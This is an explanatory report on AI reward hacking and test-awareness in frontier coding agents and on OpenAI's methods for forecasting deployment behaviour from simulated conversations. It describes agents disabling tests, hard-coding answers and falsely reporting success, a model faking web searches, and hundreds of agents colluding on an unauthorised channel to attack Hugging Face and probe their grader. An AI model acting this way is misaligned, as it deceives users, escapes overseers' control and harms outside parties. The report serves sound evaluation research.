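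In real use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of sampled conversations between its employees and Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses.

### Why do many users never see their model cheat?

People who use frontier models every day disagree about how well such findings describe those models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated in the same harness. Yet many programmers find it very useful, and some say they have never seen it cheat. If Sol treated every request as a test, it would look for answer keys that don't exist, and customers would find it nearly useless.

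They infer that Sol pursues rewards when a task looks graded and otherwise tries to do what the user wants, while keeping the programming skill it gained from RL. If so, the skill would carry over into use more than the misbehaviour.

Part of this evidence is weak, because much everyday work offers no chance to cheat. If an engineer asks how to restructure the discount system, there is no hidden answer for the model to copy. The evidence from ordinary coding tasks is stronger, because there a model could change the tests but, in these users' experience, doesn't.

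Other users report leaving an agent to work for hours, with instructions to continue until every test passed, and coming back to a message claiming success. They then found that the agent had disabled some tests and hard-coded the answers to others. Impressions from daily use can't show how common this is, because people use models differently and some check the work more carefully than others.

These reports also suggest that something other than grading may trigger the behaviour. A model might cheat when it is stuck and unsupervised, whether or not the task looks like a test. RL tasks are often long, difficult and unsupervised, while in ordinary use a person often responds every few minutes.

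Another objection is that developers probably use judging models with detailed criteria to grade open-ended work, such as software design, during training. If so, Sol may behave well in design discussions because its graders in training were harder to game, not because it detects that nobody is grading. Some of its design skill would also come directly from this training, so its good advice would be weaker evidence that skill transfers from coding tasks with automatic tests.

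These models are useful, so they can't be pursuing rewards in the same way everywhere, though they may still do so in some real tasks. Fixed habits also seem to carry over into ordinary use more easily than elaborate cheating does. For example, many people complain that a model keeps using stock phrases after they ask it to stop, perhaps because a judging model rewarded those phrases in training.

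An experiment could separate the possible triggers for shortcuts by giving an agent versions of the same coding job that differ in whether a score is shown, whether a person checks in, and whether the job is possible. Researchers could then count the shortcuts in each version. If showing a score mattered most, companies could reduce cheating by describing what they want instead of telling an agent to raise a number.

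### A test that reached a real company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

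OpenAI had unintentionally given some of the agents impossible tasks. Many of these agents looked for a way to cheat and discovered that they could communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They wrongly believed that it would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, and they wanted to get around this check.

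The incident shows that a habit confined to tests can still harm people outside them. It doesn't show that the agents would behave like this in ordinary use, because they knew they were in a graded test. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

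Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit simple reward-seeking. Several agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own chance of passing, to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this unless it had already given up on its task. Many of the volunteers may have had little to lose, because some agents specifically recruited others with little of their budget left. Training may also have taught the agents to persist and cooperate, which are useful habits in most work.

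OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so those on the message board were a small minority. Because the investigation covered only those agents, it can't show how common cheating was among the rest. A company could accidentally create some of the same conditions by giving an agent an impossible job, a large budget and an automatic check to pass.

### Building tests from real conversations

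A model that misbehaves only in some situations could do so in tests but not in use, or the reverse. Developers therefore need tests that the model can't distinguish from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI makes such tests from ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI removes identifying details from a conversation with an existing model and cuts it off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. A judging model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and OpenAI uses the rate of each kind to predict how often it will occur after release.

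To see whether these tests look real, the researchers showed complete records to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it which came from tests. They also measured metagaming. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.2.

| Setting | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated ChatGPT conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 76% |
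| SWE-bench | 100% | 29% |
| AIME mathematics problems | 99.9% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 metagamed more than 600 times as often in the reward-hacking tests as in real conversations, which fits a habit that appears only under certain conditions. But looking like a test can't be the only trigger, because the AIME problems were just as easy to recognise as a test and rarely led to metagaming. The type of work seems to matter too. The ChatGPT sample excluded Codex, so comparing it with SWE-bench also compares chat with coding. OpenAI's 0.01% figure for Codex suggests that metagaming is also rare in real coding work, although OpenAI cautions against comparing rates between models.

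The method predicts some changes in behaviour well. When the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases. Tests made from prompts that had caused problems before gave the right direction in only seven. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the method's forecasts were on average no better than assuming the rates would stay the same as in the previous model, partly because many of them hardly changed.

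One habit that reached customers was *calculator hacking*, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues classify this as reward hacking and found that an automated check of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. However, they forecast a rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

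They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and production systems, rather than to changes in what users asked. So even a test made from real conversations can differ from real use. Tools are particularly hard to simulate realistically, because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased agent use the real services could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

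In a separate experiment with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools. They gave it the code, the original conversation, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A second model then compared real and simulated attempts, and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing. When the first model didn't have these aids, the rate was 11.6%. A model in the middle of a task might still notice something that the second model missed.

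The main ChatGPT forecasts also exclude business accounts, developers who use OpenAI's models in their own software, and conversations with attached files, which together include much of the work where cheating would matter most. They test only the next reply, so they couldn't show a group of agents gradually organising an attack. Rare behaviour is hard to find even in the conversations they cover. If a model does something once in a million replies, a sample of 200,000 replies has only about an 18% chance of including at least one case.

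OpenAI and other developers usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT data. That is accurate enough for a rough check of which problems are common, but the conversations are too old to include many of the tasks people now give agents.

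Developers can also look for problems after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find misbehaviour from users' responses. This can reveal a habit that nobody thought to test for, but could miss one that users like, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.
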